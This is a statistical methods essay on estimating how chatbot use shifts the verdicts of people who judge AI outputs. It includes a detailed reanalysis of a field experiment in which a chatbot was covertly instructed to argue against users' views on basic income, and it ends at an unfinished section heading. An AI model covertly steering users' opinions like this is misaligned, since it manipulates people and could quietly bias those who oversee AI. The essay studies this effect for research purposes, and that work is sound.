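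### When the first stage is weak

The usual interval for a complier effect is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. This interval can be badly wrong if encouragement barely changes AI use, because dividing by a small and uncertain number gives erratic results. Researchers measure the strength of the first stage (the effect of encouragement on AI use) with the F statistic, which is the squared ratio of the first stage to its standard error. Many treat an F statistic above 10 as safe.

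*Valid t-ratio Inference for IV* (Lee, McCrary and colleagues, 2020) shows that requiring F to exceed 10 is too lenient. With the usual critical value of 1.96 for t, F has to exceed 104.7 to guarantee a true 5% test in every case. If researchers keep the threshold of 10, they have to raise the critical value to 3.43. The paper also proposes a method, tF, that adjusts the critical value according to F. In the version published in 2022, this correction made standard errors at least 49% larger for a quarter of the results examined, which came from 61 economics papers.

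An older method, the Anderson-Rubin interval, avoids the division. To test whether the complier effect could be 0.10 SD, researchers subtract 0.10 SD from the verdict of every judge who used AI. If 0.10 is right, the encouraged and unencouraged groups should now have the same average, apart from chance. They repeat this for every possible effect, and the interval contains the values that pass. The interval is valid in large samples however weak the first stage is. Testing for an effect of zero requires no subtraction, so it is the same as testing whether the intention-to-treat effect is zero.

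Anderson-Rubin seems the better default for a study with one encouragement. Lee and colleagues proved that tF intervals are shorter on average whenever both kinds have finite ends. But when Li (2025) applied both methods to published economics results in *An Empirical Comparison of Weak-IV-Robust Procedures in Just-Identified Models*, Anderson-Rubin intervals were shorter in about 97% of cases. Among 151 results, nearly half of those that were not significant with tF were significant with Anderson-Rubin. With several encouragements, as in the combined design, the Anderson-Rubin interval may become wider, according to *A statistician's guide to weak-instrument-robust inference in instrumental variables regression* (2025).

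None of this makes much difference in the main invented study. The first stage of 0.30 has a standard error of about 0.013, so F is about 570, and both the usual interval and the Anderson-Rubin interval run from about 0.06 to 0.34 SD. With 5,200 judges, F would stay above 104.7 until the first stage fell to about 0.14. At that point the study would need about 12,000 judges per group for adequate power, so it would be underpowered long before the usual interval became unreliable.

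Encouragement can be too weak an instrument in small subgroups. If it raises AI use by 10 percentage points among 200 experienced judges, the first-stage F-statistic is only about 2. The Anderson-Rubin interval is then unbounded, because the data can't rule out even enormous effects.

### Judges who leave

Dropout can make randomly assigned groups no longer comparable if different kinds of judges leave each group. Suppose an extra 5% of the encouraged judges quit because the reminders annoy them, and these judges had become 1 SD stricter than those who stayed. Without them, the encouraged group's average is 0.05 SD too permissive, which is almost as large as the effect the study is designed to detect.

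Researchers can calculate how much uneven dropout could bias the result. If 90% of encouraged judges and 95% of the others finish, they can remove the most permissive 5.3% of finishers from the second group, so that both groups keep the same share, then repeat the calculation with the strictest 5.3% removed instead. The two results give the possible range for the effect, assuming encouragement never persuades judges to stay who would otherwise have left. With normally distributed change scores, the intention-to-treat effect could be between about −0.03 and 0.15 SD, even before allowing for chance. It is therefore worth spending money to keep judges in the study, including those who ignore the encouragement.

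In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, about 81% of each group answered the final survey. The researchers also used 20 characteristics measured beforehand to check whether different kinds of people had stayed in each group. They had decided in advance to reweight the data if either of their two tests gave a p-value below 0.05, and neither did. This is reassuring, but the tests can't detect differences in things the researchers didn't measure, such as how irritating people found the chatbot. Dropout also reduces statistical power, even when it is equal across groups. If 81% of judges finish, a study that needs 2,610 per group has to recruit about 3,220.

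### What to register in advance

Registering a plan publicly beforehand makes it harder for researchers to choose an analysis because they like its result. For a study of overseers, the plan should name the panel cases that count, the month of the final session, the corrections for anchor items and the first verdict, and the kind of interval. It should also define the dose, including whether use at home counts and how many hours make someone a user. In the earlier example with light and heavy use, changing the number of hours alone moved the estimate from 0.30 to 0.60 SD.

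Velez and colleagues registered their plan before collecting any outcome data but reported six deviations from it. They had not specified how to turn a five-point answer into support or opposition. They had planned to check, before looking at any outcomes, whether some participants were getting enough persuasive conversations, but they ran the check about eleven hours after the final survey opened, when they had already seen preliminary results. They canceled a second survey planned for four weeks later because the first effect was so small, so the study can't show whether the effect lasted. A plan for a study of overseers should state whether a small effect will cancel the follow-up.

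The choice of the smallest effect of interest needs a justification. A developer could shift old verdicts by 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20 SD, train a preference model on each set, and use the smallest shift that noticeably changes which answers the model scores higher.

That figure can also be used to judge whether a null result is informative. A sensible rule is to count it as informative only if the whole 95% interval for the complier effect lies between minus and plus the smallest effect of interest. In the invented study, an estimate of zero would have an interval from about −0.14 to 0.14 SD, which would rule out an effect of 0.20 SD but not one of 0.10 SD.

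Estimates are rarely exactly zero, though, so even if AI had no effect, the study would have only about a 60% chance of ruling out effects as large as 0.20 SD in both directions. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 3,500 judges per group. An 80% chance of ruling out effects as large as 0.10 SD would take about 14,000 per group.

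## From an effect on individuals to a share of the observed change

In the main invented study, the complier effect and the whole pool's change over the year are both 0.20 SD. The match is weak evidence of how much of the change is due to AI, because compliers are only 30% of the 5,200 judges, while the pool's change covers all of them, including those who never opened a chatbot.

### The missing number

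AI's part of the pool's change is the sum of its effects on the judges who actually used it, divided by the number of judges in the pool. Always-users, who are 50% of the pool, all used it. So did the encouraged half of the compliers, another 15%, which brings average use to 65%. Never-users add nothing. So

AI's part = 0.50 × effect on always-users + 0.15 × 0.20 SD

The compliers' term is only 0.03 SD. The rest depends on the effect on always-users, which the study doesn't estimate. All figures in the table are in SD.

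| Assumption about always-users | AI's effect on them | Their background change | AI's part of the pool's 0.20 | Background change in the pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They respond as compliers do | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| AI doesn't affect them | 0 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.17 |
| AI affects them more than compliers | 0.34 | −0.04 | 0.20 | 0 |

AI could therefore account for 65%, 15% or all of the change. If the effect were above 0.34 SD, AI's share would exceed 100%, which would mean that background change ran in the opposite direction.

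Recruiting more judges wouldn't help, because all three rows fit the same data. Suppose always-users moved by 0.30 SD over the year, compliers by 0.24 SD with AI and 0.04 SD without it, and never-users by 0.04 SD. The encouraged group then averages 0.50 × 0.30 + 0.30 × 0.24 + 0.20 × 0.04 = 0.23 SD, and the other group averages 0.50 × 0.30 + 0.30 × 0.04 + 0.20 × 0.04 = 0.17 SD. The researchers observed these same averages. The rows differ only in how they split the always-users' 0.30 SD between AI and everything else, and the data can't settle that split because no always-user went without AI.

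The study itself caused the 0.03 SD of drift, because compliers used AI only because the researchers encouraged them. Without the study, the pool would have moved by 0.17 SD, and any part of that due to the judges' own AI use would have come from always-users.

Locher, Richardson and Stensrud (2026), in *Informative inference on the average treatment effect with instrumental variables*, treat this as a missing-data problem. To compare everyone taking a treatment with no one taking it, they need two averages they can't observe, the average outcome for always-users without the treatment and for never-users with it. Of these two, estimating AI's part in a past change requires only the always-users' average.

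The data alone usually allow a range too wide to be useful. If always-users average 6 on a scale from 0 to 10, and 2 points make one SD, their average without AI could in principle be anywhere on the scale. AI's contribution to the change could then be anything from −0.97 to 1.53 SD. Locher and colleagues give the example of a trial that invited women with extremely dense breast tissue to have an MRI scan, which 41% of them did not have. Without further assumptions, scanning everyone could have lowered the rate of breast cancer by as much as 0.45 percentage points or raised it by as much as 40. The upper figure is possible only if every woman who went without the scan would have developed cancer after having one.

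### What narrows the range

We can ask how large the unknown effect would have to be to change the conclusion. In the MRI trial, Locher and colleagues calculate that scanning would still lower the cancer rate overall unless it would have more than doubled the rate among the women who went without it. In the invented pool, AI accounts for more than half of the change if its effect on always-users is above 0.14 SD, meaning they would have moved by less than 0.16 SD without it. Never-users moved by 0.04 SD. So if AI accounts for less than half, always-users would have moved at least four times as far as never-users even without AI. This could be true of early adopters, and it is specific enough for people to debate.

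The drift of never-users is the most direct evidence on background change, and researchers can measure it among the encouraged judges who still didn't use AI. If always-users had the same background change of 0.04 SD, AI's effect on them was 0.26 SD, and AI accounted for 0.16 SD of the pool's change, or 80%. Compliers without AI also moved by 0.04 SD, which supports this assumption. However, *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (2016) explains that nobody can test whether always-users would have moved by the same amount without AI.

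A related check, which *The State of Applied Econometrics* (2016) attributes to Angrist, is whether the gap between always-users and never-users equals the complier effect. Here the gap is 0.30 − 0.04 = 0.26 SD, while the complier effect is 0.20 SD. Unless this discrepancy is due to chance, always-users must differ from the others in their background change, their response to AI, or both.

Researchers can also assume a limit on how much the groups differ. In Locher and colleagues' reanalysis of the Oregon health insurance lottery, the data alone placed the effect of insurance on the share of people using health care between −0.29 and 0.42. They then assumed that always-users and compliers differ no more without insurance than with it, and made the matching assumption about never-users. This narrowed the range to between 0.14 and 0.22.

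In the invented pool, always-users and compliers differ by 0.06 SD when both use AI. Under the same assumption, the always-users' background change is between −0.02 and 0.10 SD, and AI's part is between 0.13 and 0.19 SD, or between 65% and 95% of the change. The assumption could fail because AI may pull its users toward one standard. Two groups that look alike with AI could then have been much further apart without it.

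Another estimate uses judges' background characteristics. It follows a method from Angrist and Fernández-Val, which *The State of Applied Econometrics* also describes. The method assumes that people with the same measured characteristics respond to a treatment in the same way, whatever their type. Suppose the complier effect is 0.16 SD among new judges and 0.32 SD among experienced ones. Three-quarters of the compliers are new, so their average effect is 0.20 SD. If only 30% of always-users are new, their average effect would be 0.30 × 0.16 + 0.70 × 0.32 ≈ 0.27 SD, and AI's part would be about 0.17 SD. The assumption fails if experienced always-users respond differently from experienced compliers.

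None of these calculations replaces an experiment on always-users, such as paying them a bonus to stay off AI. Suppose 20% of the pool are always-users who would stop for the bonus, and the effect on them is 0.28 SD. They add 0.056 SD to AI's part, and the effect remains unknown only for the other always-users, who are 30% of the pool. If that effect is between 0 and 0.34 SD, AI's part is between about 0.09 and 0.19 SD. Without the experiment, applying the same limits to all always-users gives a range of 0.03 to 0.20 SD.

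It makes sense to publish the complier effect alongside any such range. *Instrumental Variables* (2014) points out that two datasets can give the same range even though only one contains good evidence that the treatment affects anybody.

### AI use that researchers don't see

The arithmetic so far assumes that researchers know who used AI, but outside use is common. *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026) cites a survey in which 58% of the British public had used a language model and 35% did so at least weekly.

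Hidden use matters most when the encouragement changes how visible it is. Suppose 10% of the unencouraged judges use a chatbot at home without reporting it, while encouraged judges use the study's free account, which records their use. True use is then 80% among encouraged judges and 60% among unencouraged judges, so the first stage is 0.20 instead of 0.30. The complier effect becomes 0.06 / 0.20 = 0.30 SD. If always-users respond as compliers do, the part of the change due to AI is average use times that effect, or 0.70 × 0.30 = 0.21 SD. With the recorded figures it was 0.13 SD.

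Asking people whether they used AI isn't a reliable way to find out. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran a short survey about drones and privacy in mid-2025 and recorded keystrokes, copying and pasting. They flagged 8% of 50 participants on Prolific and 83.7% of 49 on Amazon's Mechanical Turk as probable users of a language model. Across all their Prolific surveys, every participant denied having used one. The samples were small, and Xu and Malkin could not be certain who had used AI. But *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences*, a keystroke study of 928 Prolific participants, found a similar rate on that platform, about 9%, despite measures to deter AI use.

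People may admit to more language model use when the question is general. In a survey of around 800 Prolific users reported by Stanford Graduate School of Business, nearly a third said they had used language models in some of their survey work. None of these studies looked at people who rate AI outputs for a living. A registered experiment with about 3,000 people (AEA RCT Registry, 2026) comes closer, since its tasks include data labeling and it randomizes pay, but it has no results yet.

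Judges who use AI on the fixed case panel itself give verdicts that are partly the AI's. If equal numbers do this in both groups, it mainly dilutes the measured effect. The keystroke study's simulations suggest that undetected use at the level it found can shrink effects by 10% and raise the required sample by up to 30%. Unequal numbers are worse because they can create a difference between the groups without any change in anyone's values. If 12% of encouraged judges and 6% of the others hand the panel to a chatbot whose verdicts are 1 SD more permissive than theirs, the groups differ by about 0.06 SD, which is as large as the whole intention-to-treat effect.

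Attempts to deter participants from using AI have had mixed results. Xu and Malkin asked Prolific participants not to use AI and found no sign that any of them used it. On Mechanical Turk, where they disabled copying and pasting, at least 27.5% of participants still seemed to use AI, and 29.4% gave useless answers such as "yes" to open questions. Both studies detected AI use mainly through typed or pasted text. A panel of ratings doesn't produce such text, so its sessions need screen recordings or a supervised room.

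*Tailored to you* (2026), a longitudinal experiment on personalized chatbots, reran its analyses with participants' outside AI use added as a control. No effect of the experimental conditions gained or lost significance at the 5% level. This check is easy and worth copying, but it can't restore a contrast between groups that outside use has already removed. Contamination can also be part of the design. Velez and colleagues gave both groups a chatbot, so any general effect of using one cancels out when the groups are compared.

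A judge who never uses a chatbot still reads text written by one. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 24% of crawlable web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, up from almost none before 2022. The judge's colleagues who use AI also influence her, and their influence is easier to measure than that of web text.

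### Randomizing teams, then judges within teams

If an AI user persuades a colleague, the colleague's verdicts change too, and the gap between them shrinks. Researchers can measure this spillover by randomizing twice, first the share of each team that will use AI and then which members will use it.

Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2013), in *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?*, used this design to study help for young, educated job seekers in France. They randomly assigned 235 local labor markets to offer the help to 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of eligible people, then chose the people at random within each market. After eight months, those assigned to get help were more likely to have a stable job. But Crépon and colleagues found that the gains were temporary and came partly at the expense of job seekers who weren't offered help, so the program had very little net benefit. Comparing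 people who were and weren't offered help within the same market would have greatly overstated that benefit.

Among judges, the error would more likely be in the opposite direction, because a persuaded judge tends to move her colleagues' views the same way as her own. Suppose we divide the invented pool into 260 teams of 20. Nobody uses AI in 80 of the teams, 5 members use it in each of another 90, and 15 members use it in each of the remaining 90. For simplicity, everyone does as assigned. The table shows how far verdicts move in a year.

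| AI users in the team | Judges with AI | Judges without AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 20 | – | 0.05 SD |
| 5 of 20 | 0.22 SD | 0.07 SD |
| 15 of 20 | 0.26 SD | 0.11 SD |

In the teams with 15 users, the average verdict moved by 0.75 × 0.26 + 0.25 × 0.11 ≈ 0.22 SD, compared with 0.05 SD in teams without AI, so the true effect of AI was about 0.17 SD. Comparing users with non-users in the same team gives a smaller estimate. Within any mixed team, users moved 0.15 SD more than non-users, which implies that AI moved the average verdict in the teams with 15 users by only 0.75 × 0.15 ≈ 0.11 SD. This estimate is too small because about a third of the effect reached judges through their teammates, and the within-team comparison counts that third as background change.

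*Analyzing two-stage experiments in the presence of interference* (2016) describes two comparisons that reveal a spillover. The first compares non-users in mixed teams with judges in teams that have no AI (0.11 against 0.05 SD), and the second compares non-users in teams with different shares of users (0.11 against 0.07 SD).

This approach makes the estimates less precise. With the change scores and the within-team correlation of 0.05 assumed earlier, the estimate of the 0.06 SD spillover has a chance error of about 0.05 SD. Even 5,200 judges would be too few to detect the spillover reliably.

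The design also needs assumptions that random assignment doesn't guarantee. *Randomization Tests in Randomized Saturation Designs* (Liu, Shaikh and Zhong, 2026) sets out the usual ones, which are that AI use in one team doesn't affect judges in another, and that within a team only the number of users matters, not who they are. Both could easily fail. Judges may share a company-wide chat channel, and a respected team leader who uses AI probably has more influence than a new recruit.

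If researchers can encourage AI use but not require it, colleagues can affect the results in two ways, as *Analysis of Randomized Experiments with Network Interference and Noncompliance* (2020) explains. An unencouraged judge may start using AI because her teammates do, or she may avoid it but still adopt their opinions. The researchers therefore need data on both her own AI use and her teammates'.

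### When AI changes the culture for everyone

A two-stage design detects spillovers within teams because some teams have no AI users, but it can't detect society-wide effects because no judge can be assigned to a society without AI. If AI changes what newspapers print, what friends consider normal and what people expect of a chatbot, those changes reach both encouraged and unencouraged judges, so the difference between the two groups omits their effect. Using a group that never starts AI in a staggered rollout as the comparison has the same problem, since its members live in the same society.

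Changes in spoken language are some evidence that AI's influence can spread through a culture like this. Early versions of ChatGPT overused certain words, such as "delve". Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, tracked these words in 824,634 podcast episodes screened for unscripted speech. For each word they built a synthetic control, a weighted mix of words that ChatGPT doesn't favor, whose combined use had followed the same path before ChatGPT's release. Between 13 and 18 months after the release, "delve" appeared in science and technology podcasts about 44% more often than its synthetic control predicted.

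Use of the word later fell 15% below the prediction. Yakura and colleagues suggest that people began to avoid it once it marked them as AI users, while newer models stopped producing it so often. So a society's reaction to AI can work against AI's direct influence, and the drift among people who never used AI may reflect both.

The podcasts don't show which speakers used ChatGPT and which picked the word up from other people. A change in vocabulary is also very different from a change in values. ChatGPT may have changed the use of the comparison words too. Yakura and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that the difference between favored and other words still reflects ChatGPT's preferences. That seems right, but it means they estimate a difference, not the total effect.

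Economists call this the missing-intercept problem. For judges, it looks like this:

change in a judge's verdicts = change without any AI + b × her own AI use + c × society's AI use

Society's AI use is the same for every judge in the study, so a regression includes its effect in the intercept, the constant that applies to everyone, along with the effects of elections, scandals and whatever else happened that year. If c × society's use came to 0.03 SD, it would make up most of the 0.04 SD change among never-users, and researchers would report it as background change.

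Matthes, Nagasaka and Schwartzman (2025), in *Estimating the Missing Intercept*, work through the standard example with a simple model. When the government spends an extra dollar in one region, that region produces a dollar more than it otherwise would. But extra spending across the country leads the central bank to raise interest rates, which lowers output everywhere. Comparing regions misses this shared drop in output, so it gives the right local effect but overstates the national one.

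Multiplying an individual effect by the number of users has a similar weakness, because *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) notes that the net effect on society depends on what AI conversations displace. If judges who talk to a lenient chatbot would otherwise have talked to equally lenient colleagues, widespread AI use changes little.

### Comparing languages, regions and organizations

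One remedy in economics is to estimate the missing part from a different policy. Wolf (2023), in *The Missing Intercept*, shows that if private and public spending spread through the economy in the same way, estimates of the wider effects of government spending can supply the missing part for stimulus checks. This requires, among other things, that households and the government buy the same goods and borrow at the same interest rate. For judges' values, we would need an earlier influence on public morals that spread as AI's does and whose total effect researchers had already measured, and it is hard to think of one.

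The alternative is to find parts of society that AI has reached to different degrees, and languages look promising for this. Visokay and colleagues estimate that 32.8% of English-only pages contained AI text in August 2026, compared with 17.0% of pages with no English. From January 2025 to August 2026, the share rose by 10.8 percentage points a year on English pages, 4.8 points on non-English pages and 8.1 points overall.

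If never-users who live and work in English became 0.02 SD more permissive in a year than never-users in other languages, and AI text caused the difference, then each point of growth in the share of AI text would have moved verdicts by 0.02 / 6.0 ≈ 0.0033 SD. Growth of 8.1 points would then account for about 0.027 SD of the year's background change.

That figure is correct only if English speakers and others would have changed equally without AI, although they follow different news and vote in different elections. If AI's influence crosses from one language to another, the comparison will understate it. The share of AI text on the web must also track what people read, but Visokay and colleagues found that AI text is rarest on the most central websites and most common on little-known ones. Two languages provide only one comparison between languages, even with thousands of judges. The comparison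 also cannot detect an influence that reached all languages equally.

Regions within a country may not differ enough in exposure to AI. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) reports that by late 2024, AI-assisted writing in consumers' complaints about financial services had spread broadly across regions and was only slightly more common in cities.

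Matthes and colleagues estimate national effects from regional data by modeling how all regions move together over time. Besides the usual assumptions of a regional comparison, they assume that the underlying shocks are uncorrelated and that a few common factors describe the shared movements. They learned little about the national effect of government spending from yearly data on US states, but found large and significant national effects of stock market wealth using quarterly data on counties. To use this method, a study of overseers would need verdicts on the same cases from many places, every few months, for years. Some places would also have to respond more strongly than others to the same advance in AI, by a known amount.

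Organizations differ widely in how much AI they use. On the web, 29.5% of .com pages and 5.8% of .gov pages contained AI text. An agency that restricts AI is probably more cautious in other ways too, so comparing its judges with a company's would reintroduce self-selection at the employer level. Randomly choosing which organizations encourage AI use would avoid this problem and capture effects that spread among colleagues. But this would require dozens of willing employers, and it would still miss effects that reach both groups through shared sources such as newspapers.

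## Reading a finished field experiment

No study of overseers is ready for review yet, but Velez and colleagues' experiment on hidden persuasion raises many of the same problems. It lasted eight weeks, took place during fairly ordinary chatbot use, and tested a treatment that many participants never received. The researchers concluded that survey experiments probably overstate the political danger of persuasive chatbots. A reviewer would check how well the data support this conclusion and whether it also holds for people who judge AI outputs.

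### Three groups and one policy

Velez and colleagues emailed almost 5 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and fewer than one in a thousand enrolled. Participants then spent four weeks using a custom-built chatbot for paid tasks such as planning trips and checking political claims. Most persuasion experiments use an unfamiliar chatbot, but the researchers wanted participants to become familiar with this one, as they might be with ChatGPT. Average trust in it rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale.

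The researchers then put 3,160 active users into blocks of 20 people with similar views and habits, and split each block at random into three groups:

- **Stealth (1,422 people):** for eight weeks, the chatbot argued against the user's existing view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever a conversation offered a natural opening.
- **Control (1,106 people):** the chatbot had no such instruction.
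- **Single-shot (632 people):** the chatbot had no such instruction either, but the final survey included one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

Every participant received $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations. Velez and colleagues wanted to give hidden persuasion a good chance of working, so they chose basic income as the topic, because few Americans have fixed views on it and it fits into conversations about jobs, money and automation.

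The outcome was the average answer, on a five-point scale, to three questions: whether the government should provide a basic income, whether it should pay all adults about $1,500 a month, and whether everyone should be guaranteed enough to live on. The researchers reversed scores where necessary so that a positive number always meant movement toward the chatbot's side. Otherwise, supporters moving down and opponents moving up would have canceled out.

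Participants answered these questions twice in the final survey, before and after a short chat. The answers before the chat measure the effect of the eight weeks of hidden persuasion. The answers after it measure the effect of the openly persuasive conversation, since the other groups chatted about something unrelated.

### From 60% exposure to 0.068 SD

In the stealth group, basic income came up in at least one conversation for 60% of users. The intention-to-treat effect was 0.034 SD (standard error 0.018), or about 0.05 of a point on the five-point scale. The comparison combines the control and single-shot groups, which had used the same chatbot until then and differed by only 0.009 SD.

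The evidence that hidden persuasion had any effect is modest. Velez and colleagues' preregistered one-sided test gave p = 0.025, but a two-sided test would have been borderline significant. The evidence that the effect was small is much stronger, because the upper end of the 95% interval is 0.069 SD. This precision came partly from six earlier measurements of each person's views on basic income. Without them, the standard error would have been roughly twice as large. An overseer study could gain precision in the same way by giving judges the case panel several times before the experiment starts.

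The 60% figure is not the first stage, because the chatbot sometimes mentioned basic income without taking its assigned side. When it was supposed to argue against the policy, it often started by acknowledging the benefits. Velez and colleagues counted people as treated if the chatbot had argued its assigned side to them at least once. Among those who answered the final survey, being in the stealth group raised that share by 51 percentage points. So

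complier effect = 0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.067 SD

The published figure, calculated from unrounded numbers, is 0.068 SD, with a standard error of 0.035. Monotonicity is easy to accept here because fewer than 1% of people in the other groups heard such an argument, so there were almost no always-users, and the instruction seems unlikely to have prevented anyone from hearing one.

The single openly persuasive conversation moved people by 0.36 SD, about ten times the intention-to-treat effect. Velez and colleagues also treated support for the $1,500 payment as a vote. On that measure, eight weeks of hidden persuasion changed 1 vote in 100, and the open conversation changed 21 in 100.

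The weekly survey estimates showed no clear growth over the eight weeks. The seven estimates ranged from −0.020 to 0.023 SD, and none was significant. But the surveys included only one of the three questions, and each estimate had a standard error of 0.017 to 0.020. In addition, two-thirds of the stealth group hadn't encountered the subject by the end of week five. The surveys could therefore easily have missed a slow rise to 0.034 SD.

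### One conversation or several

The complier calculation only counts whether someone had a persuasive conversation, although some people had many. The whole stealth group averaged 1.21 persuasive conversations per person, and 44% had at least one. Those who had any therefore averaged about 1.21 / 0.44 ≈ 2.7, so 0.068 SD is the effect of several conversations.

Coding a graded dose as yes or no inflates the estimate, as in the earlier example of light and heavy use. Marshall (2016), in *Coarsening Bias*, treats this as a hidden failure of the exclusion restriction. In his example, replacing years of schooling with a yes-or-no measure of finishing high school tripled the estimated effect of education on voting Conservative in Britain. His remedy is to divide by the rise in the amount of treatment, which here gives about 0.068 / 2.7 ≈ 0.025 SD per conversation, if people who answered the final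 survey had the same ratio of conversations as everyone else.

This correction strengthens the researchers' main contrast. An openly persuasive conversation had about five times the effect of all the hidden persuasion a complier received, but about 14 times the effect of one hidden conversation.

Velez and colleagues also tested whether the effect was larger for people who got more hidden persuasion. They took each person's conversations from the four weeks before the experiment and replayed the first turns with the stealth instruction on, to predict how often the chatbot would find an opportunity to persuade. The third of users with the most predicted opportunities had an average of 1.87 persuasive conversations during the experiment, compared with 0.78 in the lowest third. But the effect was no larger for people with more predicted opportunities, changing by −0.003 SD (standard error 0.021)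 for each standard deviation of predicted exposure.

This is weak evidence for a flat dose-response curve, because the openings came from people's own habits. Random assignment makes stealth users comparable with the rest within each third, but it doesn't make the thirds comparable with each other. Someone who often asks a chatbot about layoffs and rent may have thought more about basic income and be harder to persuade, which could cancel the effect of hearing more arguments.

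The thirds were also too small to show a modest effect of dose. Each had about 840 respondents, so the difference between the top and bottom thirds has a chance error of roughly 0.044 SD. If each hidden conversation moved people by 0.025 SD, the extra 1.09 conversations would add only 0.03 SD. An effect of 0.36 SD per conversation, like that of the open conversation, would have produced a difference of about 0.39 SD, which would have been easy to detect.

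Another comparison points weakly the other way. Arguments for basic income were easier to work into a conversation than arguments against it. People assigned to hear the case for it had an average of 3.0 conversations that mentioned it, compared with 1.8 for those assigned to hear the case against, including people who never encountered the subject. Among people with a prior view, the hidden arguments moved opponents of the policy more than supporters (0.057 against 0.022 SD), even though the open conversation moved opponents less (0.22 against 0.42 SD). We would expect this if more exposure had more effect. But Velez and colleagues did this analysis after seeing the results, people's prior views weren't randomly assigned, and the difference could easily be chance.

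Randomizing the dose would have settled the question. For example, the chatbot could have used every opening with half of the stealth group and every third opening with the other half.

### Noticed bias, new features and a missing follow-up

Stealth users were slightly more likely than control users to say that the chatbot was biased (by 0.12 SD) and that it was trying to persuade them (by 0.13 SD). If they noticed because the chatbot had argued with them, their reaction is part of the argument's effect, and the exclusion restriction holds. The restriction fails if the instruction also changed replies that never took the assigned side, perhaps by making answers about welfare a little less sympathetic. With the complier estimate, the researchers would then attribute the effects of those changes to the conversations they counted.

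People may also have resisted because they noticed bias, which would help to explain the small effect, but this can't be the main reason. People rated the openly persuasive chatbot as far more biased (1.28 SD above the unrelated chat), and it still changed their views. Stealth users also trusted the platform about as much as the others and used it about as often, although they were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. The differences in perceived bias were only just significant (p = 0.049 after correction for multiple tests).

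Velez and colleagues added the news story and suggested topics partway through for all three groups, so the comparison remained fair. But the 60% overstates how often hidden persuasion would reach people in ordinary use. The researchers estimate that reaching the same exposure without these features would have taken another 11 weeks.

Before the study, stealth users reported using AI slightly more often than other participants did (p = 0.02). A chance difference of that size is unsurprising across 20 characteristics, and adjusting for it changed the main effect only from 0.034 to 0.035 SD.

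The canceled follow-up survey matters more, because it would have shown how much of the 0.36 SD effect from the open conversation lasted. People in that group answered minutes after the chat, whereas many of the hidden arguments were days or weeks old when people answered. The researchers canceled the survey because the first effect was so small, which is understandable for the stealth group, where there was little left to fade.

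### Why a single conversation did so much more

The large effect of the open conversation is in line with earlier experiments. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with chatbots. Leading models told to persuade typically moved opinions by about 9 to 12 points on a 100-point scale. In the study by Velez and colleagues, the open conversation moved people by 0.49 points on a scale that spans four points, or about 12% of the range. So these voters were no harder to persuade than other people once they discussed the subject.

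The models were also persuasive. In a separate test with 1,000 people on Prolific, a single conversation about basic income moved views by 0.56 SD with the platform's default model, DeepSeek V3.2, and by 0.82 SD with its other model, Claude Sonnet 5. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that Claude models were the most persuasive of those tested. However, only 28% of participants in the field experiment ever switched to Claude Sonnet 5, the more advanced model.

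One explanation for the gap is that participants rarely encountered persuasive messages. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, separate persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and then accepting it. Survey experiments pay people to receive the message. In the field experiment, basic income came up in only about 3.4% of the stealth group's conversations. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, argues that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them once you have it. A week before the field experiment appeared, Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argued that AI's persuasiveness in studies had not carried over to the real world.

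The other explanation is that the hidden messages were weak even when they were delivered. The median stealth conversation had 54 words in sentences that named basic income, compared with 212 in the open chat. Length and detail seem to matter a great deal. Hackenburg and colleagues found that each additional factual claim went with about 0.3 points more persuasion. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, chatbots made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited them to human message length and speed, they made about 12 and lost their advantage over trained debaters.

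The published numbers allow a rough split between these explanations:

| Who and when | Effect | Increase over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone in the stealth group, at the end | 0.034 SD | – |
| Compliers | 0.068 SD | 2.0 times |
| Compliers with an opening in the last 24 hours | 0.14 SD | 2.1 times |
| One open conversation, measured right afterward | 0.36 SD | 2.6 times |

Rare delivery explains only the first doubling of the tenfold gap, because the complier effect already leaves out people the argument never reached. The second doubling suggests that the effects faded within days. The rest of the gap is consistent with a short aside being less persuasive than a focused discussion. It is uncertain how much of the gap comes from fading and how much from weak messages, because the 0.14 SD estimate has a standard error of 0.05 and people who had discussed money or work the day before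 the survey may differ from others.

An earlier test on the same platform supports this. During the weeks when participants were getting used to the chatbot, Velez and colleagues randomly assigned them a version that argued social media is good for mental health or one that gave a balanced account, and paid them to discuss the subject. The one-sided version moved opinions by 0.17 SD relative to the balanced one, although its aim was also hidden. This suggests that secrecy did not make the basic income arguments weak. Unlike in the basic income experiment, people had come to talk about the subject.

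The social media effect was 0.10 SD after three weeks, between 0.06 and 0.08 SD for several weeks after that, and 0.03 SD and no longer significant after about nine weeks. The researchers had not registered this test in advance, and between a third and a half of participants missed each survey, though at similar rates in both groups. The effect in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiment also faded, with 36% to 42% of it remaining after a month. *AI out-persuades expert humans* reports a fall from 12.9 points to 1.9 after a median of ten months. If the 0.36 SD effect faded at these rates, it would be about 0.14 SD after one month and 0.05 SD after ten. The tenfold gap is therefore partly due to when the researchers measured each effect.

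### What carries over to overseers

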